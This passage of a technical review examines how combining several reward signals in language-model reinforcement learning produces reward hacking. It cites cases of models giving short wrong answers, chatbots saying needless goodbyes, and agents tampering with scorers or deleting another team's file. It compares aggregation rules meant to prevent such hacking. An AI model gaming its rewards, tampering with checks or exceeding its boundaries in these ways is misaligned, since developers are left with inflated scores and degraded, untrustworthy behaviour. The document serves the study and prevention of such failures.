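Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on predicted Love reactions. They then tested the three resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts per model.

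| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions did increase, although the estimate for the smaller weight is imprecise (95% interval about 1% to 19%). Safety scores fell somewhat in both models. Much of the change was in tone, with more cheerful answers and more exclamation marks. But the model with the largest weight also began to end conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

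In the predictor's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. This is causal Goodhart, since saying goodbye does not make the conversation pleasant. A more accurate predictor of hearts might not help, because users could really be giving hearts to the goodbyes.

The helpfulness signal did not stop this, though it might have been expected to. Han and colleagues found that helpfulness and Love reactions were generally positively correlated, but a correlation across ordinary answers does not show how much a needless goodbye would lower the helpfulness score. The training design may also have weakened the check, because each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model therefore probably did not score the answers that were earning Love rewards. If so, it could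 discourage goodbyes only indirectly, through what the policy learned on other prompts.

The researchers limited the problem by choosing the smaller weight. With that weight, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggested rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, but left this for future work.

### Checking evidence by keyword

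In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards on models that answer questions about images. On their safety task, a model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen models of four sizes with three rewards, each adding something to the one before.

The first reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked whether the answer contained keywords from a reference answer. The third checked for keywords describing what was in the image and subtracted points for invented details. A much larger Qwen model then judged which of the trained models' answers were reward hacking.

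| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding answer keywords to the reward reduced hacking at every model size. A model that refuses a harmless question misses the keywords in the reference answer, so needless refusals now lower its reward. Even so, the largest model trained with this reward did worse on 26.4% of the questions than it had before training, compared with 54.9% when the reward measured only form.

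Adding a reward for image keywords increased hacking at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. A model can earn this reward by mentioning objects without using the image to reach its answer, and doing so doesn't lower its score on the answer check. The increase was larger on questions where it was unclear whether the model should answer. On these, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%.

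On a second task, reading charts, Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge whether the evidence in an answer matched the chart. This check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They concluded that extra evidence helps only when the check is reliable.

That explanation is plausible, but the task changed along with the check, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference. The researchers also used the same model as the judge in training and to identify hacking. If that model accepts certain kinds of false evidence, a policy could learn to produce them without raising the measured hacking rate. A fairer comparison would use both kinds of check on the same task, and a model other than the training judge to evaluate the results.

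### Hacking rates in current models

Hacking rates varied widely between models in the Gray Swan tests of December 2026, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. It counted an agent as hacking if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary that it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

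Many models fell between the extremes. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and four models with publicly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan (2026) funds its own public tests but also carries out private evaluations for AI developers.

According to TechRadar, the company says that models often learn reward hacking in training, so differences in reward design could explain part of this range. But the tests measure finished models and do not show how many reward signals each developer used. A low rate could come from several signals that penalize one another's exploits, but also from a single better checker, training tasks with fewer loopholes, or direct training against known forms of cheating. A high rate does not show that a developer used few signals,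 because many signals could all have rewarded the same exploit.

Comparing models from the same developer does not solve this problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, more than three times Opus 5.5's, but the two models may differ in much more than their rewards.

The choice of test matters too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models from four developers multi-step tasks in which they could skip checks or tamper with the evaluation. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% to only 13.9%, although the paper tested a different set of models.

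To measure the effect of extra signals, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different numbers of signals, keeping the tasks and amount of training the same, and then give every copy the same test. Published training recipes would not replace this experiment if the models they describe also differed in other ways.

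## How training drifts to the easiest signal in a sum

Li and colleagues trained copies of the same language models on the same problems for the same number of steps, varying only the rewards. When they added a reward for short answers to the reward for correct ones, the models became much worse at mathematics.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a short answer earns 1, and the reward is the sum. A long correct answer and a short wrong one then score the same, but the short wrong answer is much easier to produce. If the policy solves a hard problem 30% of the time by reasoning at length, it earns 0.3 on average. It can earn at least 1 every time by guessing in a few words, so training pushes it toward short guesses.

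### A model with two signals

Li and colleagues analysed this problem in a model with one prompt and two signals, each worth 0 or 1. The main signal rewards performance on the task, such as correctness, and the side signal rewards a secondary property, such as brevity. The policy can attempt the task, take a shortcut that always earns the side signal, or do nothing useful. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

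| Action | Both signals | Side signal only | Main signal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here η is the chance that one answer satisfies both signals, and ρ is the success rate on the main task in the remaining cases. Write f(main, side) for the aggregation rule, and suppose that it treats the signals alike, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1). The average rewards are

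shortcut: ηf(1,1) + (1 − η)f(1,0)

attempt: ηf(1,1) + (1 − η)[ρf(1,0) + (1 − ρ)f(0,0)].

Subtracting the attempt's reward from the shortcut's leaves

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

This gap is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule gives more reward for one signal than for none, so even a policy that is very good at the task earns slightly more from the shortcut.

For example, in a plain sum with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut earns 1.10 on average and the attempt earns 1.01. Suppose people care mostly about the task, so that the true reward is 0.9 times the main signal plus 0.1 times the side signal. The attempt is then worth 0.83 and the shortcut only 0.19.

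Li and colleagues calculated how GRPO would change a policy that starts by attempting the task 45% of the time, taking the shortcut 5% of the time and doing nothing useful the other 50%. At first the policy attempts the task more often, because attempts are already common and earn far more than doing nothing. Once the useless action has almost disappeared, the shortcut's small advantage over the attempt shifts the policy towards the shortcut, and its lead grows as the policy tries it more often. After about 10,000 updates the policy takes the shortcut 99% of the time. The true reward rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured.

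The theorem shows that the shortcut's probability approaches 1 from any starting policy. It assumes that the aggregation rule treats the signals alike, rewards an answer more for satisfying one signal than for satisfying none, and never lowers the reward when an answer satisfies an additional signal. It also assumes a single prompt, the three actions above, average updates instead of noisy samples, and no KL penalty. The theorem describes only where training ends up, and getting there can take a very long time. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one calculation needed a million updates.

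The shortcut earns more than the attempt in this model because it reliably earns the side signal. If it earned that signal only with probability σ when it did not satisfy both, the factor 1 − ρ in the gap would become σ − ρ, and the attempt would earn more whenever the task was easier than the shortcut (ρ > σ).

The result counts as hacking only if people would prefer the attempt to the shortcut. When the true reward is a weighted sum, they prefer the attempt if ρ times the main signal's true weight exceeds the side signal's true weight. Here the product is 0.81, well above the side signal's weight of 0.1. If people really valued brevity as much as correctness, the shortcut would be the better choice.

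### Results with language models

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The main signal came from an automatic check of the final answer to hard mathematics problems. In one experiment the side signal rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. In another it rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had one.

The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts, after 500 training steps.

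| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Correctness and side signal, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Correctness 0.9, side signal 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |

With equal weights, the brevity reward cut the larger model's average answer from 310 tokens to 9. One problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The smaller model, when trained on correctness alone, reasoned for 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. When trained on the sum, it answered 1 in 8 tokens and showed no reasoning. The reward for negative answers had an even stronger effect, making at least 99.9% of both models' answers negative.

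Results were similar for programming. Li and colleagues rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The larger model's pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.108, and most of its programs exited almost immediately.

Accuracy collapsed in only some of the runs. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B learned to fit its reasoning within the limit and kept its accuracy above 0.5, compared with 0.766 when trained on correctness alone. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters also lost only part of its accuracy to a brevity reward (0.579 against 0.708). With the reward for negative answers, the Qwen model did as well as the correctness-only model for most of the run, then collapsed to 0.044, so a short test run could easily have missed the collapse.

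A KL penalty did not solve the problem in the smaller Qwen models, which still collapsed at a weight of 0.01 and learned almost nothing at a weight of 1.

The researchers added these side rewards on purpose. No developer would deliberately reward negative answers, and one who wanted brevity might choose something gentler than a 200-token cut-off. The experiments show that summing rewards can ruin performance on the main task, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

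### Why a small weight may not help

Giving the side signal less weight seems an obvious remedy. In the two-signal model, taking the shortcut gains the side signal's weight but gives up the main reward, which an attempt would earn with probability ρ. An attempt therefore earns more on average when the ratio of the side signal's weight to the main signal's is below ρ. Weights of 0.9 for the main signal and 0.1 for the side signal should then be safe for any problem with ρ above about 0.11.

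GRPO can undo this because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. The table shows the effect on three groups of eight answers, with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity.

| Group of eight answers | Rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct and long, six wrong and long | Two of 0.9, six of 0 | Correct +1.73, others −0.58 |
| Two wrong and short, six wrong and long | Two of 0.1, six of 0 | Short +1.73, others −0.58 |
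| One correct and long, one wrong and short, six wrong and long | 0.9, 0.1, six of 0 | Correct +2.63, short −0.08, others −0.42 |

When no answer is correct, a short wrong answer gets the same boost as a correct answer gets in the group with no short answers. Reducing the side weight to 0.001 would not change this, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the rewards. The small weight works as intended only when the group also contains a correct answer.

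Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with 0.4% if the chance is 50%. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved held-out problems on only 6.8% of attempts. At that rate, more than half of its groups would contain no correct answer.

Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for the side signal when no answer can satisfy both signals. If the policy starts out mostly attempting the task, the side weight can be up to 88% of the main weight when ρ is 0.7, but only 21% when ρ is 0.3. If the policy starts out mostly taking the shortcut and ρ is 0.3, even a side weight of 0.1% of the main weight is too large. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so there may be no single weight that is safe for all of them.

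The experiments partly support this. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model using the reward for negative answers, with side weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 when only correctness was rewarded. The larger model avoided the collapse at a weight of 0.1, perhaps because it learned to solve enough problems before negative answers became common. With the brevity reward, it collapsed even at that weight.

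### Ordinary rewards and adaptive weights

Rewards that a developer might actually choose can fail in the same way, as Yuan, Fan and colleagues found in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards: one for a correct answer, one for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, and one for length. The length reward was lenient, giving full marks up to 2,800 tokens and none from 3,000.

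Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the totals shows that the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had begun to write very short, neatly formatted wrong answers. This is hard to recover from because once nearly every answer is wrong, most groups contain no difference in correctness for GRPO to reinforce.

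Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. For each signal, their method tracks a running mean μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean, Δ. In the mathematics runs, the signal's priority was

softplus(5(μ̄ − μ)) × (1 + σ/μ) × softplus(−5Δ),

where μ̄ is the average of μ over all the signals. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The priority therefore rises when a signal lags behind the others, when its scores vary widely relative to their mean, or when it is getting worse. The method then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

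Suppose accuracy, format and length are each scored 0 or 1, with constant means of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.95. The formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.78 and the other two about 0.11 each. A wrong answer with good format and length then earns 0.22 instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.78 instead of 1.

The table shows the Qwen model's average scores, out of 100, on three mathematics benchmarks.

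| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model less accurate than it was at the start, yet a developer who compared models by the mean of the three scores would still have chosen it. Adaptive weights gave the best accuracy but lower format scores, mainly because long solutions to hard problems often hit the token limit before the model closed the required tags. On the hardest benchmark, the format score was 42.7 with adaptive weights and 93.4 with fixed weights. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, gained less accuracy (18.6 against 15.9) and lost almost nothing on format.

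Yuan and colleagues found a similar drift when models had to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. In one case, the passages contained the correct answer, a man named Rob Davies. The model cited the right passage and described the government department it mentioned, but never gave his name. Drift was much weaker when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tended to rise together. With those rewards, the adaptive weights raised the Qwen model's average score only from 78.9 to 79.5, and the scores came from the same reward model used in training.

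The main results come from single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. A more basic weakness is that the method favours signals with low scores whether or not they matter. Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers shows how this could go wrong. Before training, the smaller Qwen model gave correct answers 6.8% of the time and negative answers 0.7%. With those starting values, the formula would give the reward for negative answers about three times the weight of correctness. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive weights correct an imbalance between rewards but do not check whether they are valid.

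### Normalizing each signal separately

A signal can also dominate a sum because its scores vary more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for very large groups and uncorrelated signals, each signal's correlation with the reward that GRPO uses equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, if two signals have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the reward are then 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the signal that varies less.

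MO-GRPO corrects this by normalizing the signals before adding them. It subtracts each signal's group mean and divides by that signal's standard deviation. Both correlations in the example then become 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English to Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Before training, a small Llama model failed to write in Chinese 14.7% of the time. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, because easy text in other languages also scored well for readability. MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's only 33.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO.

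Repairing the readability scorer worked about as well. When the researchers added a large penalty for text that was not in Chinese, GRPO's failure rate fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Much of the original damage therefore came from a flaw in one reward, and the flaw mattered more because that reward also varied more.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each signal separately for another reason. When GRPO compares two answers and one satisfies neither of two signals, the better answer gets the same rescaled reward whether it satisfies one signal or both, so the policy has no extra incentive to satisfy both. GDPO makes that reward twice as large for satisfying both signals as for satisfying one. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add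 signals.

GDPO can also avoid the problem with small weights, because it applies the weights after normalizing each signal. In the group with two short answers and no correct ones, a weight of 0.1 gives each short answer 0.17 instead of 1.73. A correct answer in a group where two of the eight are correct gets 1.56, and the final rescaling preserves the ratio between 0.17 and 1.56. Li and colleagues did not test this weighted version.

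Even with GDPO, small changes in the weights had little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to competition problems exceeded the limit, while lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

Separate normalization can reduce the drift, but it doesn't make a hard signal easier to earn. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Two larger models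 ended below their original AIME accuracy with both methods, though shorter reasoning may explain some of that loss.

Yuan and colleagues also tried GDPO in their own setting. With fixed equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO. This suggests that GRPO's rescaling caused much of the loss of accuracy. But GDPO and PPO still scored below the original model's 55.9%, so changing the algorithm did not fully solve the problem.

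In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum. On the larger Qwen model, pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the reward for negative answers. Correctness and brevity were both scored as 0 or 1, so MO-GRPO had no difference in scale to correct. A short wrong answer could still earn full credit for brevity, particularly in groups where every answer was wrong.

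Li and colleagues calculated how MO-GRPO behaves in the two-signal model, although their theorem does not cover it. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, even a policy that mostly attempts the task drifts to the shortcut if η is below 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

Equal influence can also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues note that safety may matter more than style, and that some reward models are less reliable than others. Normalization can also magnify noise. If the readability scores of eight answers differ by only a hundredth of a point, dividing them by their standard deviation makes those trivial differences count as much as large differences in another reward.

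### Does every added reward create a new exploit?

In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. They are discussing reward shaping, in which developers add rewards for properties such as length, format or partial progress to help a policy learn. They consider a single reward for the final result harder to hack because the policy has fewer ways to increase it.

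The survey does not test the claim, but several experiments fit it. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye for no reason only after they added a reward for predicted Love reactions. Li and colleagues also trained models on the sum of three signals: correctness, brevity and negative answers. The policy learned to exploit the brevity reward and then the reward for negative answers as well. The larger Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy fell to 0.018, compared with 0.207 when brevity was the only side signal and 0.503 with correctness alone.

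Li et al. and Yuan et al. instead blame the aggregation rule. They point out that the collapse can occur even when every signal measures something worthwhile, as correctness, format and length do. On this view, the problem is a rule that lets an easy signal make up for failure on the main task, not the use of several signals.

The two positions are compatible because the effect of an extra signal depends on how the signals are combined. If the reward is the sum of the signals, a new signal can raise the reward of an answer that does badly on all the others. If the reward is the lowest signal, a new signal can never raise an answer's reward, but it can lower a good answer's reward and so change which answer scores highest.

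Using only one signal is not safe either. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, a single evaluator accepted empty answers, and the Qwen Team's model learned to refuse almost every request when it was rewarded only for safety.

The three-signal experiment is the most direct evidence that the rule for combining signals matters more than the number of signals. With the same three signals, the larger Qwen model kept an accuracy of 0.452 when the side signals counted only for correct answers.

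## Rules that stop one signal from paying for another

When signals are simply added, a high score on one can make up for failure on another, which is why short wrong answers could earn as much reward as long correct ones. Four other aggregation rules limit this: the minimum, the product, the constraint and conditional credit.

### The minimum

Under the minimum rule, the reward is the lowest of the J scores:

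reward = min(r₁, …, r_J).

Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while another scores 5 for each. The first ranks higher if the scores are added, by 11 to 10, but the second ranks higher if answers are judged by their lowest score, by 5 to 2.

The drawback of using the minimum is that only the lowest score affects the reward, so raising the lopsided answer's helpfulness from 9 to 10 doesn't change its reward. With yes-or-no signals, the minimum is 1 if an answer satisfies every signal and 0 otherwise. If the policy almost never satisfies one of them, nearly every answer gets a reward of 0, and GRPO can't improve the policy using a group whose rewards are all the same.

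Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the minimum of correctness and the reward for negative answers. On the roughly 95% of problems without a negative answer, even a correct answer received no reward. The smaller Qwen model stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone. The larger model fell to 0.051, and 76% of its final answers were negative. The minimum never rewards a wrong negative answer, but on most problems it doesn't discourage one either, so a habit rewarded on 5% of the problems can probably spread to the rest.

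### The product

The product rule multiplies the scores. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. One reward model scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores safety s from 0 to 1, and

reward = h × s.

When the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A borderline answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45. A refusal that explains itself and suggests safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so get 0.6. Unlike the minimum, the product rises when either score does, unless the other is 0.

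Between the extremes, the product still lets a high score on one signal partly make up for a low score on another. Scores of 1.0 and 0.6 give 0.60, which beats the 0.56 from scores of 0.7 and 0.8, although the minimum ranks the second pair higher. The product also requires non-negative scores, because two negative scores multiply to a positive reward. For yes-or-no signals, it equals the minimum and has the same problem when the policy rarely satisfies one of the signals.

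OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Its o3 model gave full technical details in reply to a question about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The new training, called safe-completion, evaluates the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of full answers, general answers that leave out dangerous details, and refusals that offer alternatives, and then goes through reinforcement learning with the product reward. The helpfulness score counts both direct help and indirect help, such as a safer suggestion.

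The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. According to an automatic grader, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when it was clearly benign or malicious. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores lowest on that scale, so more informative refusals can account for much of the gain. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activities.

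Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of its answers that they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower than the other model's.

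GPT-5 also did better than o3, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This is good evidence for the training method as a whole, but weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores. The new model had different example answers as well as a different reward, and the study did not test adding the two scores instead.

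### A softer product

Most reward models do not score answers from 0 to 1, and their scores mean something only relative to other answers to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, convert such scores before adding them. For each signal j, they choose a reference answer and compare its score, rⱼ,ref, with the new answer's score, rⱼ. The combined reward is

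Σⱼ log σ(rⱼ − rⱼ,ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the standard model of human preferences, σ(rⱼ − rⱼ,ref) is the probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference on that property. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If judgements of the different properties are independent for any given prompt and answer, the combined reward is the logarithm of the probability that the new answer beats the reference on every property.

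Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99 respectively. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on the sum favours neither. The log-sigmoid rule favours the balanced answer because the product of its two probabilities is 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the other.

The transformation also reduces the reward for raising an already high score. With a KL penalty weight of 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the policy about 10 times as likely to give that answer when it trains on raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely when it trains on transformed scores. A learned reward model probably cannot distinguish two such good answers, so training on raw scores would change the policy a lot in response to noise.

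Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the rule by training a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal, and the reference for helpfulness was a score that only about 15% of the original model's answers exceeded. The transformed rewards gave better results than the plain sum at every strength of the KL penalty, according to a held-out evaluator. The plain sum usually did badly on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and its results worsened when the policy moved far from its starting point.

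The protection depends on where the scores lie. When scores are far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so losing a point on one signal lowers the reward about as much as gaining a point on another raises it, as in a plain sum. With yes-or-no signals, each satisfied signal adds the same fixed amount, and GRPO's rescaling makes the rule identical to a plain sum. When Li and colleagues tried the rule on such signals, accuracy collapsed just as it had with the sum.

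### The constraint

A constraint maximizes one signal while limiting another. If R measures helpfulness and C is a cost that is positive for harmful answers, the goal is to

maximize the average of R, subject to an average C of at most 0.

In practice, training maximizes R − λC and adjusts the penalty weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

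For example, suppose a harmful answer has R = 5 and C = 3, and a safe one has R = 2 and C = −1. When λ is 0.5, the harmful answer scores 3.5 and the safe one 2.5. The policy then gives more harmful answers, which pushes the average C above 0 and raises λ. Once λ passes 0.75, the safe answer scores higher.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers more helpful. Each of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 gave worse results than the adjustable weight. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal to the other,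 and moderate weights improved both goals by less.

The adjustable weight does not account for all of the drop in harmful answers, because from the second round the researchers also trained on new prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model. In the later rounds, the cost model misclassified the safety of about 15% of answers.

Constraints can also stop training from raising a reward model's score past the point where it is useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that combine several reward models. Each model has a threshold beyond which a higher score no longer indicates a better answer. The researchers found that these thresholds depend strongly on how the models are correlated, so a threshold measured for one model alone may be wrong for the combination. Their method adjusts the weight given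 to each reward model to keep every score within its useful range.

Developers first have to find the thresholds. When Dai, Chen and colleagues reimplemented the method, they did this by training policies without a KL penalty and comparing the reward model's scores with those of a gold model. Developers without a good held-out evaluator cannot do this reliably. The weights can also adjust too slowly. The original method used a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1, which left them high for too long after the policy had met its target. Dai, Chen and colleagues used a simple cut-off instead.

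### Safety compensation

A limit on the average cost can hide unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, so training does not penalize the second answer even though it is unsafe. They confirmed this with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

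Dai, Pan and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be safe, but they settled for safety on average because the stricter goal was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues return to the stricter goal by replacing the cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. The costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, and the penalty still applies.

The table compares the two methods. A cost model judged one set of answers, and GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts.

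| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, average limit | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, penalty on each answer | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, average limit | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, penalty on each answer | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with the average limit met that limit easily, but the cost model still rated almost a quarter of its answers unsafe. The per-answer penalty improved safety for both models and slightly raised their helpfulness scores. But the penalty's weight can only rise, up to a fixed cap, so a cost model that wrongly flags some harmless answers could keep raising it.

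Negative costs can offset positive ones if a method averages them before discarding negative values. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a penalty that cannot fall below 0, but applies it to the average cost, so with costs of −10 and +5 the penalty would be 0. Other methods change the limit itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

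### Conditional credit

Under conditional credit, a side signal counts only if the answer also satisfies the main signal. Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating and calculate the reward as

M × (1 + Σ wₖSₖ)/(1 + Σ wₖ),

where M is the main signal, each Sₖ is a side signal and wₖ is its weight. With brevity as the only side signal and a weight of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1.

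They proved that in their two-signal model, training with this reward always leads the policy to attempt the task if attempts sometimes succeed and the two signals do not always occur together. A short wrong answer now earns the lowest possible reward, so GRPO never reinforces it. Conditional credit also avoids the problem with small weights, because in a group with no correct answer, every reward is 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

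A policy can still give up some accuracy for brevity. Suppose long solutions are correct 60% of the time and short ones 40%. With a brevity weight w of 1, long solutions earn 0.30 on average and short ones earn 0.40, so training favours the less accurate short solutions. In general, short solutions earn more if their accuracy exceeds the accuracy of long solutions divided by 1 + w. The theorem does not capture this because it assumes that attempts and shortcuts satisfy both signals equally often. A smaller weight should limit the loss, but the choice of weight mattered little in tests on the smaller Qwen model, where weights from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone.

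In *Router-R1*, Zhang, Feng and You (2025) used a similar rule for a model that forwards questions to other language models. If the model's output has the wrong format, it receives −1 and loses any reward for correctness or low cost. They adopted this rule partly to reduce reward hacking. But in their main experiments, the reward for low cost had a weight of 0, so those results provide little evidence about whether the rule can restrain that reward.

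### Choosing the main signal by trial

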